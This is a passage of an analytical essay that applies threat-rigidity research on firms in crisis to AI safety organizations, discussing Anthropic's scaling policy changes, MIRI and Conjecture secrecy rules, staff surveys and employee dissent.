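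Earlier ties made this possible. Toyota's suppliers regularly lent each other staff, visited each other's factories and studied production problems together. Koritsu Sangyo finished the first trial valve on 3 February. This 320-person firm had worked with Aisin for decades and sent junior executives there for training, so its staff needed little explanation. Companies also began work without agreeing a price, because they assumed Aisin would treat them fairly. Aisin later reimbursed their direct costs, and Toyota paid its main suppliers 1% of their sales to it from January to March, more than 15 billion yen in all.

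Nishiguchi and Beaudet say the suppliers also had commercial reasons to help. Most were losing money every day that Toyota's plants stayed shut, and they risked losing future orders if they refused. Toyota was also more involved than the phrase "self-organization" suggests. It kept at least 300 people at Aisin throughout the first three weeks and pressed Denso to raise its output. *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire*, the version of the study published in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the crisis as needing little direct control by a leader. That seems accurate about how companies made valves, but less accurate about how hard they tried.

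The recovery also relied on habit. Taiho's managers said they used just-in-time methods to make the emergency valves because they knew no other way to work. Engineers who had spent years finding and fixing bottlenecks did the same with an unfamiliar part. So the Toyota group's dominant response was a method of solving problems, which is far more useful in a new situation than a fixed product or procedure.

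The fire changed the group's strategy much less. None of the companies that Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed was considering giving up just-in-time production, and unconfirmed reports suggested that Toyota would go on buying nearly all these valves from Aisin. Nishiguchi and Beaudet defend this as reasonable, because holding spare stock of every part would cost too much. They may be right, but the fire tested whether the group could find new ways to reach a goal everyone already agreed on. A newspaper whose readers are moving online doesn't have an agreed goal to work toward.

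### Crises that leaders create on purpose

When a factory keeps low stocks of parts, a single broken machine soon leaves the next stage of production without parts, and somebody has to fix the cause. Nishiguchi and Beaudet argue that such "mini-crises" train people for larger ones, such as a factory fire. Toyota accepts a system that fails easily, partly because its workers learn from the failures.

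Michael Barnett and Michael Pratt proposed a more dramatic version of this idea in 2000. They suggested that leaders can create an "autogenic" (self-generated) crisis to start change before an outside threat becomes urgent. They argued that an organization in immediate danger has too little time and money to search for alternatives, while one whose danger is years away has both but feels no need to. An artificial crisis is meant to create urgency while there is still time to search.

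For example, the head of a profitable camera company might announce in a good year that nobody will buy film in ten years, stop investing in it immediately, and ask every department for a new plan. If she waits until film sales collapse, she will have less money and her best engineers may have left.

Employees respond to the threat they perceive, so an announcement that frightens them enough to drop their habits may also frighten them enough to narrow their thinking. The expectation of further layoffs seemed to have this effect on creative work at the electronics company Amabile and Conti studied. The newspapers Gilbert studied had money and, at first, time, but their managers were still alarmed enough to move authority to headquarters and reduce experiments.

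A leader who creates a crisis also decides what the danger is, and probably has a remedy in mind. Groups tend to offer fewer alternatives when leaders push their own solution, so the organization could change rapidly to a single untested plan. That would overcome habit, but it would be closer to groupthink than to a wider search.

An artificial crisis seems most likely to work if it is small, people can solve it, and the leader leaves the solution to them. Just-in-time production roughly meets these conditions. An empty parts bin shows workers that something has gone wrong without threatening their jobs, and the trouble ends when they fix it. A false warning that the company is about to fail meets none of these conditions, and employees who discover the deception may not believe the next warning. Barnett and Pratt offered a theoretical model but did not test it, so these conditions are inferences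 from other studies.

### Manville after the asbestos lawsuits

The American company Manville, which had built its business on asbestos, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1982 because of lawsuits from people whom asbestos had made ill. *Shaken, but Alive* (1991) uses the company to argue that catastrophe makes organizations rigid and detached. They rely on their existing strategies, routines and resources to get through the threat, and deal with their problems only after it has passed, if they survive.

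The article compares this with post-traumatic stress disorder. Traumatic events can overturn a person's basic beliefs, such as that the world is reasonably safe. A catastrophe can likewise contradict what an organization's members believe about their work. At Manville, they had presumably believed they made a useful product. The members then need new beliefs when the shock has left them least able to form any. In the 1981 model, people hold on to old responses because they are aroused and short of information, whereas here they may have plenty of information but be unable to accept what it implies.

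The comparison is suggestive, but an organization doesn't have a mind that can be traumatized. Legal caution is a simpler explanation for some of the detachment, because a company facing thousands of claims has good reason to admit nothing and say little. Manville's bankruptcy also doesn't look like a habitual response, since it was highly unusual for a company to file while still solvent. Like Gilbert's newspapers, Manville could have been inventive in its finances and rigid in its operations.

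*Shaken, but Alive* questions the usual advice that a threatened organization should transform itself, because an organization under threat is unable to do so. As a middle course, it recommends "behavioral self-blame", a psychological term for blaming a harm on one's specific actions, which can be changed, rather than on one's character. A company might conclude that it failed to act on medical warnings and change how it handles them, without first having to decide that its whole history was shameful.

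Self-blame has a more hopeful role in this proposal than in the 1981 model, where it divides a group. Either could happen, depending on whether members blame a procedure they can fix or the people in charge. One company's example illustrates the proposal but doesn't show that it works.

### Conditions for a flexible response

Spare resources helped in several of these cases, but only if they were the right kind. The Toyota group had almost no spare valves, and its plants were already working at full capacity. But it had general-purpose machines, skilled people managers could reassign, and unusually high profits to pay for the recovery. A large stock of valves would have kept the plants open longer, but it wouldn't have helped anyone learn to make them.

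Authority helped most where local managers already had it before the crisis. In the hardest-hit industries, decentralized manufacturers benefited from having decentralized years earlier. DuPont had to redesign its organization during the recession and spent months arguing about it. At Toyota, managers and workers often acted without waiting for permission or proper invoices, but their long training had given their superiors reason to trust them. If a company delegates for the first time in an emergency, many inexperienced people may make expensive mistakes.

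Outsiders contributed knowledge that the threatened organization lacked. Gilbert's less rigid ventures hired people who had not learned to think in terms of a printed page. Aisin's engineers needed help from Denso's because their own expertise was in machines they no longer had. But DuPont changed course without outsiders. Its young managers had already worked out an alternative, and senior executives had to be willing to reconsider it. Organizations may therefore benefit from someone with both a different view and enough standing to make others act on it.

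Separate units let people try different things at once. If one of Aisin's helpers had failed, the others could have continued. Gilbert's separate ventures could also move away from print without first persuading the newsroom. But separation makes it harder to coordinate work and share knowledge. Aisin had to reconcile valves from dozens of makers, and a newspaper's online staff may ignore useful knowledge in the newsroom. The Toyota group limited these problems through its meetings and exchanges of staff.

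Finding these conditions in success stories is easier than testing whether they matter, because survivors are over-represented among published cases. Toyota, DuPont and Manville all survived, and Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed only companies that had taken part in the recovery. Other companies may have had money, delegated authority and plenty of outside advice and still disappeared. If they disappeared as often as companies without these advantages, the advantages would not explain the survivors' success.

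The large study of the Great Recession has a version of this problem too. Aghion and colleagues could calculate an American plant's growth only if the plant appeared in the data for both 2006 and 2009, which excludes plants that closed in between. Most of the missing plants had merely rotated out of the survey's sample. But if delegation led some plants to take risks that forced them to close, studying only the survivors would make delegation look safer than it was. The limited evidence on survival suggests that delegation instead helps firms survive. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of Swedish firms by Bradley and colleagues, in which more independent firms were more likely to survive downturns, although independence is only a rough proxy for a manager's freedom to decide.

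## Whether existential-risk framing is the kind of threat that was studied

The newspapers, car-part makers and manufacturers in these studies faced threats to their own business. AI safety organizations mostly warn of a danger to everyone, which may affect an organization quite differently. Someone who says that fear of extinction has made these organizations rigid is making four claims:

1. Threat narrows organizations.
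2. Existential-risk framing is a threat of the kind that narrows them.
3. AI safety organizations have narrowed.
4. Threat explains their narrowing better than other causes do.

The diagnosis holds only if all four claims are true. If a reader gave the first claim a 70% chance, and each of the others a 70% chance if the earlier ones held, the diagnosis would have about a 24% chance. The evidence for the first claim is mixed, and it comes from studies of threats such as layoffs, recession and thin air. If existential-risk framing works differently, AI safety organizations could still consider a narrow range of alternatives, but for another reason, such as hiring from the same few circles.

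### How the risk compares with the crises in the studies

Extinction easily counts as harm to the vital interests of an individual who thinks it is coming, but it less clearly threatens an organization in the same way.

A retailer loses money when its customers leave, but an AI safety charity may gain donors and recruits as more people come to fear AI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports that leaders of the field who met at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security broadly agreed that it was short of talent, not funding. Individual groups may still be poor, but the field seems to lack the general scarcity that, in the 1981 model, leads managers to cut costs and tighten budgets.

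The table compares existential risk from AI with the threats in the earlier studies. Its last column shows how each difference affects the prediction that an organization will narrow its alternatives.

| Feature | Earlier studies | Existential risk from AI | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is threatened | Usually the organization's money, independence or survival, or its members' safety | Humanity, including the staff | Weakens it for organizations, less so for individuals |
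| Surprise | Often high | Low, because people have expected the danger for years | Weakens it |
| Time to decide | Minutes to months in most cases | Probably years, but nobody knows how many | Weakens it |
| Feedback | Results usually appear while there is time to react | Possibly none before the catastrophe | Weakens the cycle of failure and further narrowing |
| Duration | Half an hour to several years | Possibly decades | Weakens it, unless people become exhausted |
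| Perceived control | Varies | Low for any one organization | Strengthens it slightly |
| Source of blame | Often an outsider | Rivals, the whole field or one's own employer | Weakens it where people blame their own side |
| Expected success | Rarely measured | Varies enormously | Weakens it among pessimists |

Low control over existential risk strengthens the prediction only slightly, because a control-reducing threat takes away an organization's power over its own affairs. A small research group may have almost no influence over whether humanity survives and still decide freely whom to hire and what to study. Feeling powerless may also make its members expect to fail, and in the 1981 model, expecting to fail divides a group.

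Biological weapons show how little feedback there can be. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies end.

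A company that can't tell whether its safeguards are working has no clear failure to make it narrow its options again. It also gets little warning when a familiar safeguard stops being useful, so it could keep a bad habit for years for reasons that have little to do with fear.

### Blame and the expectation of success

Staw and colleagues expected a threatened group to close ranks only if its members blamed an outside source and thought they could win. Consider three invented organizations that all believe AI could end humanity:

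- A research institute blames careless AI companies. Its staff think they have found a method for controlling advanced AI and expect the companies to adopt it. The model predicts that they will draw together, support their director and press doubters to agree.
- A second institute has spent ten years on a method that its own staff now think was a mistake, and they expect to fail. The model predicts dissent, an insecure director and looser control.
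- An AI laboratory blames rival laboratories for forcing the pace and sees no way to slow them or stay ahead of them. Its staff blame outsiders, as the first institute's do, but they don't expect to win. The model again predicts division.

In the third case, the model's prediction depends on the laboratory's staff being pessimistic as well as blaming rivals. If they thought they could keep a lead and use it to make AI safe, the model would predict that they close ranks, because they would have both an outside opponent and a reason for confidence.

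In the 1981 model, an organization whose members think doom is nearly certain should be arguing and losing people, contrary to the common picture of fearful people huddling together. If it is instead united and obedient, the model doesn't explain why, and groupthink or loyalty to a founder might explain it better. Its members could still read too narrowly as individuals, since the model's conditions about blame and success concern group cohesion.

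Expectations varied widely in the leaders' survey. In February 2026, before the summit, 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people put the chance at 70% or higher.

The median respondent therefore thinks humanity will probably avoid both outcomes this century. This is weak evidence of the confidence the model requires, because someone can expect humanity to survive through luck or other people's work. Some respondents also doubted that disempowerment would be a catastrophe if human values lasted. Testing the 1981 condition would require asking people whether they expect their own organization's plan to succeed, and whom they would blame if it didn't.

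The respondents don't represent the whole field either. A commenter named Jan objected that the organizers had partly selected attendees who shared one cluster of ideas, and guessed that it covered about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed groups with other outlooks, including the campaign for a pause and academic machine learning.

### How people in the field experience the risk

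The evidence that people in this work feel strained is better than the evidence that they feel threatened in the 1981 sense. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website ClearerThinking, surveyed people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. In a June interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez, 2026), he said between 60 and 110 people answered, depending on the question.

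*Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* reports the main figures, for 80 people:

| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (feeling like a fraud) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder. Most could still work but struggled to rest, stay motivated and keep work within limits. This resembles long-term strain much more than the alarm of Kamphuis's volunteers, who thought they might faint within half an hour. Fear of death, the answer closest to fear of extinction, was the least common problem on the list.

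These figures have two serious weaknesses as evidence about AI. The survey included people who work on farm animals, and the post doesn't report their answers separately. People who were struggling may also have been more willing to take part. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes "a fair amount of burnout" at Constellation, a workplace shared by several AI safety organizations. This suggests that burnout is a real problem there but doesn't show how common it is.

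Ordinary insecurity at work could explain much of the strain. One commenter compared Greenberg's results with surveys of early-career academics and found similar problems. For example, 45% of Greenberg's respondents had considered cutting back or leaving, while 51% of academics in one survey had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. (The commenter used GPT to find the figures, and the surveys asked different questions, so the match is only rough.)

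Another commenter replied that AI safety is well funded and lacks academia's shortage of jobs. The first commenter answered with data on temporary work. Of 647 people who had completed AI safety or governance fellowships, 21.5% had done another such fellowship. Of 18 people whom the training programme MATS followed after they finished an extension, three (17%) were unemployed five months later. The MATS sample is small, but a researcher who has to apply for a new grant every few months has reason to feel anxious even if she thinks AI is harmless.

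A survey in Australia and New Zealand has the same complication. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel* used interviews of about an hour each with 35 people to list 15 barriers to having an impact and two fairly common symptoms of poor mental health. Twenty of those who then answered the survey didn't have a job in AI safety but hoped to get one, so their distress might come from being unable to enter the field.

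Worry about extinction also affects who joins AI safety organizations. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers, whose answers suggest that existential risk isn't their main concern. People who choose AI safety work are presumably far more worried than other AI researchers before they start. If they consider a smaller range of dangers, they may have done so before they joined. Showing that threat narrowed their thinking would require following the same people from before they became worried.

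### A threat that lasts for years

The largest body of research on how leaders behave during long-running danger is about states. The political scientist Michael Brecher started the International Crisis Behavior project in 1975. By the time of Brecher (2018), *A Century of Crisis and Conflict in the International System*, the project had data on 476 international crises since the end of the First World War, or 1,052 foreign policy crises when counted separately for each state involved. The researchers also studied 33 protracted conflicts and wrote 29 detailed case studies of how leaders made decisions.

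The researchers treated each crisis within a long conflict separately. The dispute over North Korea's nuclear weapons, for example, has lasted since 1993 and included several crises. For each crisis, they compared leaders' behaviour at different levels of stress, from the period before the crisis to the period after it.

Existential risk from AI seems closer to the protracted conflict than to a crisis. A crisis would be a particular event, such as one of the security incidents at AI laboratories in 2026. If the comparison holds, an organization that has worried about extinction for ten years should show little extra narrowing in an ordinary month and more during an incident. Similarly, the United Nations speeches on the Middle East became simpler shortly before wars, although the conflict lasted throughout.

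People may also habituate to a danger, responding less and less as it recurs without causing harm. Habituation could explain why the rise in directive leadership after the 2008 financial crisis had faded by 2010, but the danger had also receded, so managers may have felt relieved. AI safety organizations would be a better test. Many of their members think the danger is growing, so relief could not explain a decline in directive leadership there.

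Long stress can have the opposite effect and exhaust people, as it may have done to General Lee. But he was losing men and supplies, while AI safety as a whole has been gaining people and money. Exhaustion seems more dangerous for staff who can't stop working than for the field's decision making in general. No study has measured whether tired AI safety workers consider fewer alternatives.

### Whether a short deadline makes the threat acute

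The best argument for treating existential-risk framing as an acute threat is that some people think little time is left. Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), he wrote that the company's leadership saw "a reasonable probability" of AI crossing two important danger thresholds within two years. One concerned weapons, such as biological ones, and the other concerned AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

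An organization that has two years for a job that needs five is under time pressure from the first day, even though two years is far longer than a fire crew has. Time pressure alone narrows the search for alternatives. Anthropic's previous policy was widely understood to require protecting such systems from theft by state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without a pause, potentially of years, or something close to one. The harm would also be irreversible, so nobody could count on learning from a first failure.

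Some of those who responded before the summit held similar views. The survey's organizers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Twenty-two percent of respondents gave at least even odds of AGI by 2030. Those who expected it sooner also tended to think the risk was higher, though the relationship was weak (*r* = −0.25). Someone who expects AGI soon and thinks the risk is high could well feel that she is in an emergency.

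But most of the field's leaders don't expect the decisive moment so soon. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, seven years after the survey, and catastrophe wouldn't have to follow immediately. Seven years is enough time to commission studies, argue, hire critics and abandon a plan that isn't working. Karnofsky's statement was about abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and he added that he didn't think current systems posed a high catastrophic risk.

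The leaders also have time to plan. In memos for the summit, they proposed crisis plans and exercises for different futures. An event that an organization has planned for isn't a surprise in Hermann's sense, so planning makes a later emergency less likely to be a crisis. A plan for the wrong emergency could still encourage a familiar but useless response.

Existential-risk framing looks like a chronic threat for most of these organizations. It may be acute for people who expect only a year or two, and a study that averaged them with everybody else could miss the effect. Researchers should record how much time people think is left, and how much time they think their work needs, before measuring how many alternatives they consider. Of these two estimates, existing surveys cover only the time left.

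### Catastrophe and competition at Anthropic

An AI laboratory also faces the threat that competitors will overtake it. This threat resembles those in the management studies much more closely, because it concerns the company's own revenue and independence, results arrive within months, and everyone knows who the competitors are.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, shows how hard the two threats are to separate. It linked levels of AI ability to the safeguards each would require, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that an escape clause made this commitment conditional. A later version of the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

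The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause. The policy now separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic instead promised regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals. Williams and Freund note that the company didn't lower its existing safeguards, but the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

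Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem. It argued that if careful companies paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also cited the uncertainty of its tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no single company could achieve. Firstpost reports that the company mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

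These reasons point more towards competition than towards a sudden fear of catastrophe. But Anthropic connects the two by arguing that falling behind would make a catastrophe more likely. A sceptic will reply that this is a convenient belief for a company that makes money by staying ahead. The argument could be sincere and correct as well as convenient, so its convenience doesn't show which threat influenced the decision more.

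Karnofsky gives a more revealing account of pressure inside the company. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause and been "extremely damaging to the company". He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. This is close to restriction of information, and the harm people feared was commercial. Karnofsky had campaigned for the new policy, which gave him a reason to stress the old one's faults, but the admission is unflattering for an employee to make.

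The revision itself fits threat-rigidity poorly. Karnofsky had pushed for it for about a year, so it wasn't a hurried reaction to a surprise, and he described it as correcting flaws in the design. Anthropic then issued four more versions by 8 July, according to the changelog in a later edition, so it was not clinging to its main safety policy, whatever the size of each change.

But a supporter of the theory could say that Anthropic's real habit is to train and release better models, and that it gave up a rule to protect that habit. Both descriptions are reasonable, so anyone using the case as a test has to decide which habit counts as the dominant response before looking at the outcome.

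A commitment in an appendix to the new policy could help separate the competitive threat from the threat of catastrophe. If Anthropic develops a model that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. A clear lead would remove much of the competitive threat but leave the danger of catastrophe, so an observer could see whether Anthropic's decisions changed. But Anthropic itself would judge whether it was ahead, and it warns in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to know.

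## Secrecy, dissent and insularity in AI safety organizations

Threat-rigidity is a claim about the information an organization uses, so secrecy alone is weak evidence for it, because a laboratory can publish nothing and still read all its critics. But secrecy can indirectly reduce the information an organization uses, since outsiders can't find mistakes in work they haven't seen, and colleagues who aren't allowed to discuss a project can't help with it. It therefore helps to look separately at what AI safety organizations disclose, what they share internally and what they take in from outside.

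Several AI safety organizations say they keep secrets because of information hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines these as risks that come from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Secrecy for this reason doesn't require fear to have narrowed anyone's thinking, because a calm researcher who thought her discovery would speed up dangerous AI would also keep it secret.

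### What MIRI and Conjecture keep from outsiders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that spent much of its history working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2018 it made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

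Soares, who led MIRI, gave several reasons. He said MIRI was in a hurry, and its researchers could work faster if they didn't stop to explain half-formed ideas, which would be of little use to others anyway. He compared such ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which became easy to share only after James Clerk Maxwell had turned them into equations.

He also worried that a better understanding of alignment might help people build more powerful AI, though he thought this depended on the kind of discovery. He gave interval arithmetic as an example of the safe kind. It replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which limits errors but doesn't make computers faster, so a similar alignment discovery would be safe to publish. His example of the other kind was probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to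 discovering machine-learning methods that can. A similar alignment discovery could speed up dangerous work many years later. Soares thought it was very difficult to predict which kind a discovery would be.

Soares even claimed that secrecy widened the search for ideas. Researchers had been avoiding whole lines of thought because the results might be unsafe to publish. At closed retreats, where they knew nothing would leave the room, they reported thinking and brainstorming more freely. If they were right, keeping information from outsiders broadened MIRI's own thinking, the opposite of what threat-rigidity predicts. But these were the researchers' impressions, and Soares didn't compare the number or quality of ideas from open and closed sessions.

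Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism from researchers elsewhere. He said these were why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years before, and that it could now accept them because money was less scarce and outreach seemed less important. The timing therefore had at least as much to do with MIRI's improved finances as with any new alarm, although Soares said that the speed of recent progress in machine learning worried many of his colleagues. MIRI had also been cautious for years. Even before 2018, it checked its theory of logical induction, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, for possible dangers before releasing it.

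Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He didn't list secrecy as a possible cause, though it could have contributed to poor execution by keeping critics away. Outsiders couldn't judge why the project failed because they hadn't seen the work.

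Soares wrote that the danger of helping AI developers mattered less if AGI was near, because MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence how developers built it. On that reasoning, MIRI should have become more open as AGI seemed closer, whereas threat-rigidity predicts that fear would have made it more secretive. The table shows how MIRI's outlook and disclosure changed.

| Date | MIRI's stated outlook | What it disclosed |
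|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI is a likely cause of catastrophe, but its timing is very uncertain | Most new research stays internal |
| 2020 | The main undisclosed project has largely failed, and most other groups' proposals look poor | Most research stays internal, with some theoretical work published |
| January 2024 | The field is very unlikely to solve alignment in time | Policy and public communication probably come before research |
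| 2025 | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone | A bestselling book, a draft international agreement and governance papers |

In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 9 years away and the mean was 14.6. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes growing pessimism about alignment alongside growing hope that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development. MIRI became more public as it became more pessimistic, which counts against the idea that greater danger simply makes an organization more secretive.

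But MIRI also changed the kind of work it does. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026 and $2.3 million on research, apparently mostly into governance, and said it still supported a small amount of alignment research. It has since started AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel. A book about the danger of AI would not have been the kind of information hazard Soares described in 2018, so MIRI may have moved to work that needs no secrecy without changing its view of secrecy. A fair test would compare how it handled the same kind of technical result in 2018 and 2025.

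In 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published a stricter policy, its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. It covers only information that could bring AGI sooner, such as code or a theory that helps people train AI systems faster. It even forbids staff to reveal that Conjecture is using a published technique for this purpose, because that would draw attention to the technique. The policy expressly excludes information that would merely damage the company's reputation.

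Soares's timing argument doesn't help much with Conjecture, which thought AGI was only a few years away and worked on large models like those the leading companies were building. Publishing a faster way to train them would be just as dangerous if AGI were near. The method would also be valuable to a competitor, so commercial secrecy would lead to many of the same rules, although Conjecture's policy gives only safety reasons. The policy was still on Conjecture's website in August 2026, but that doesn't show that the company still enforces it.

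Not every organization with these worries has chosen secrecy by default. A LessWrong discussion, *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp. public*, quotes Anthropic as saying it reviews each release individually, weighing its benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating AI. The difference might reflect how afraid each organization is, but it could just as easily reflect what each one studies. MIRI was looking for wholly new foundations for AI, and the uses of such foundations are harder to foresee than those of, say, a test for an existing model.

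### Secrets between colleagues

Conjecture also restricted what its own staff could tell each other. It classed every project as public, private (open to certain groups) or secret (open only to named people). Staff could say they worked on secret projects but not what the projects were, and ideally nobody else would know how many there were. Where possible, staff were to share information about private and secret projects in conversation rather than in writing.

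The policy's reason was that a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, and their chances are independent, the probability that all of them keep it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With five people it is about 77%. Dividing up information this way is sensible even if nobody is frightened, provided that leaks are very harmful. The policy also acknowledged a drawback, saying that most ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and that their entire value comes from sharing them.

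The procedure makes it easier to start a secret project than to open one up, so an organization using it can gradually become more closed without becoming more afraid. Anyone could ask to make a new project secret, and the answer was normally yes. Opening a secret project to a wider group required the agreement of every member and of an "infohazard coordinator", a role first held by a leader named Connor. If each of six members had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all six would agree only about 53% of the time.

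The coordinator role is also an example of constriction of control. As coordinator, Connor had access to every secret and private project, could veto adding someone to a secret, and decided whether a leak was intentional. Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked intentionally. But the policy put the burden of proof on Connor if he refused a request for secrecy. It also applied to senior leaders, and the whole company was to review it every quarter. Someone has to know all the secrets to prevent duplicated work, but a different person could judge the leaks.

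*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) shows more clearly what such rules are like in practice. In it, members of a small team that Soares loosely mentored from September 2022 describe their work. The team could share its own ideas but needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the project was meant to teach them how he thought, members found it hard to tell which ideas were his. Kwa said that this discouraged them from sharing anything.

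Soares also withheld most of his detailed ideas from the team, because he thought the ideas were close to insights about building more capable AI. According to Kwa, Soares thought the team was unlikely enough to succeed that telling it more wasn't worth the risk. An open-minded person could have made the same judgment about information hazards. But his low estimate of the team's chances may have been partly self-fulfilling, because a team with less information is presumably less likely to succeed.

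Kwa thought the team had been too cautious. The fear was that the team's way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up work there, and he thought there was too little evidence for this. He would have kept the work public until it produced impressive results, and only then made it private. Publishing at first would have brought criticism early, when a young team most needs it. The weakness of this policy is that, if Soares is right about how hard discoveries are to judge, some dangerous ideas will already be public by the time the work is made private.

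Another member, Jeremy Gillen, called the security rules "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. Peter Barnett's view was somewhere between the two. It's hard to blame secrecy for the project's poor results when the team members disagreed about it and also mentioned their inexperience, the difficulty of the problem and trouble communicating with Soares.

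Kwa also described a restriction unrelated to the rules. Soares seemed so distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood something that team members learned to express less disagreement. This is similar to the self-censorship in groupthink, but it could also occur in any small research group with a forceful mentor, whether or not the group studies extinction.

### Employees who criticise their companies

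OpenAI's restrictions on former employees are much harder to justify as protection against information hazards. In May 2024, press reports revealed that the company had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity, and it released most former employees from these agreements.

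A promise not to criticise a company covers much more than technical secrets. It would stop a former employee from saying that her managers ignored a safety test, even if she revealed nothing about how to build a better model. Conjecture's secrecy policy, which didn't cover reputational harm, would have let her say this. Legal advice and concern for the company's reputation explain the OpenAI agreements more simply than threat-rigidity does, because American employers commonly ask departing staff for such promises. The threat to equity that staff had already earned was more unusual. To attribute that threat to fear of catastrophe, one would have to show that OpenAI's terms became harsher as its leaders grew more worried about AI, and that the terms at comparable software companies didn't.

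The agreements may still have restricted information inside OpenAI. People who have just resigned are often the best critics of an organization, since they know it well and no longer need a promotion. If they have to keep quiet, neither managers nor anyone else can hear their criticism.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about the risks of advanced AI. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other channels fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

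All four of the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. They were willing to dissent, but seem to have thought it was risky to attach their names. Two years later, in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. That doesn't necessarily mean dissent had become much safer or much more common, because the industry had grown, the two letters made different requests, and signing is less risky when a thousand colleagues do it too. The share of eligible employees who signed would be more informative.

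Open dissent is good evidence against complete conformity but weaker evidence against restricted information, because a company can tolerate an open letter and then ignore it. Employees may also write publicly because nobody listened to them in private. To find out whether dissent affects decisions, researchers would have to trace objections through a company's records and count how many reached the people making a decision and how many changed it.

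Dissent doesn't refute the 1981 model either, because the model predicts dissent when members blame their own organization or expect to fail. Many people who sign such letters presumably think their employer is part of the problem. Dissent would be stronger evidence against the model if it came from people who blamed an outside rival and expected to win. A list of signatures doesn't show whom the signatories blamed or whether they expected to win.

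MIRI handled a smaller disagreement more openly. When it announced in January 2024 that policy and communication would probably take priority over research, it included an objection from a staff member, Lisa Thiergart, in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that could convince government advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI laboratories, and less reliance on philosophical arguments aimed at the public. MIRI kept its priorities, but its governance team has since published technical papers for policymakers, which is partly what she recommended. Her objection may or may not have influenced this.

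### What comes in from outside

Kwa provides the most direct evidence that secrecy kept useful criticism out. After about a year, his team talked to an outside researcher named Buck, who pointed out many problems with its research and its plan for having an impact. Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. This is one member's judgement, made after the project had disappointed him, but it matches Soares's 2018 prediction that MIRI would get less feedback from other scientists.

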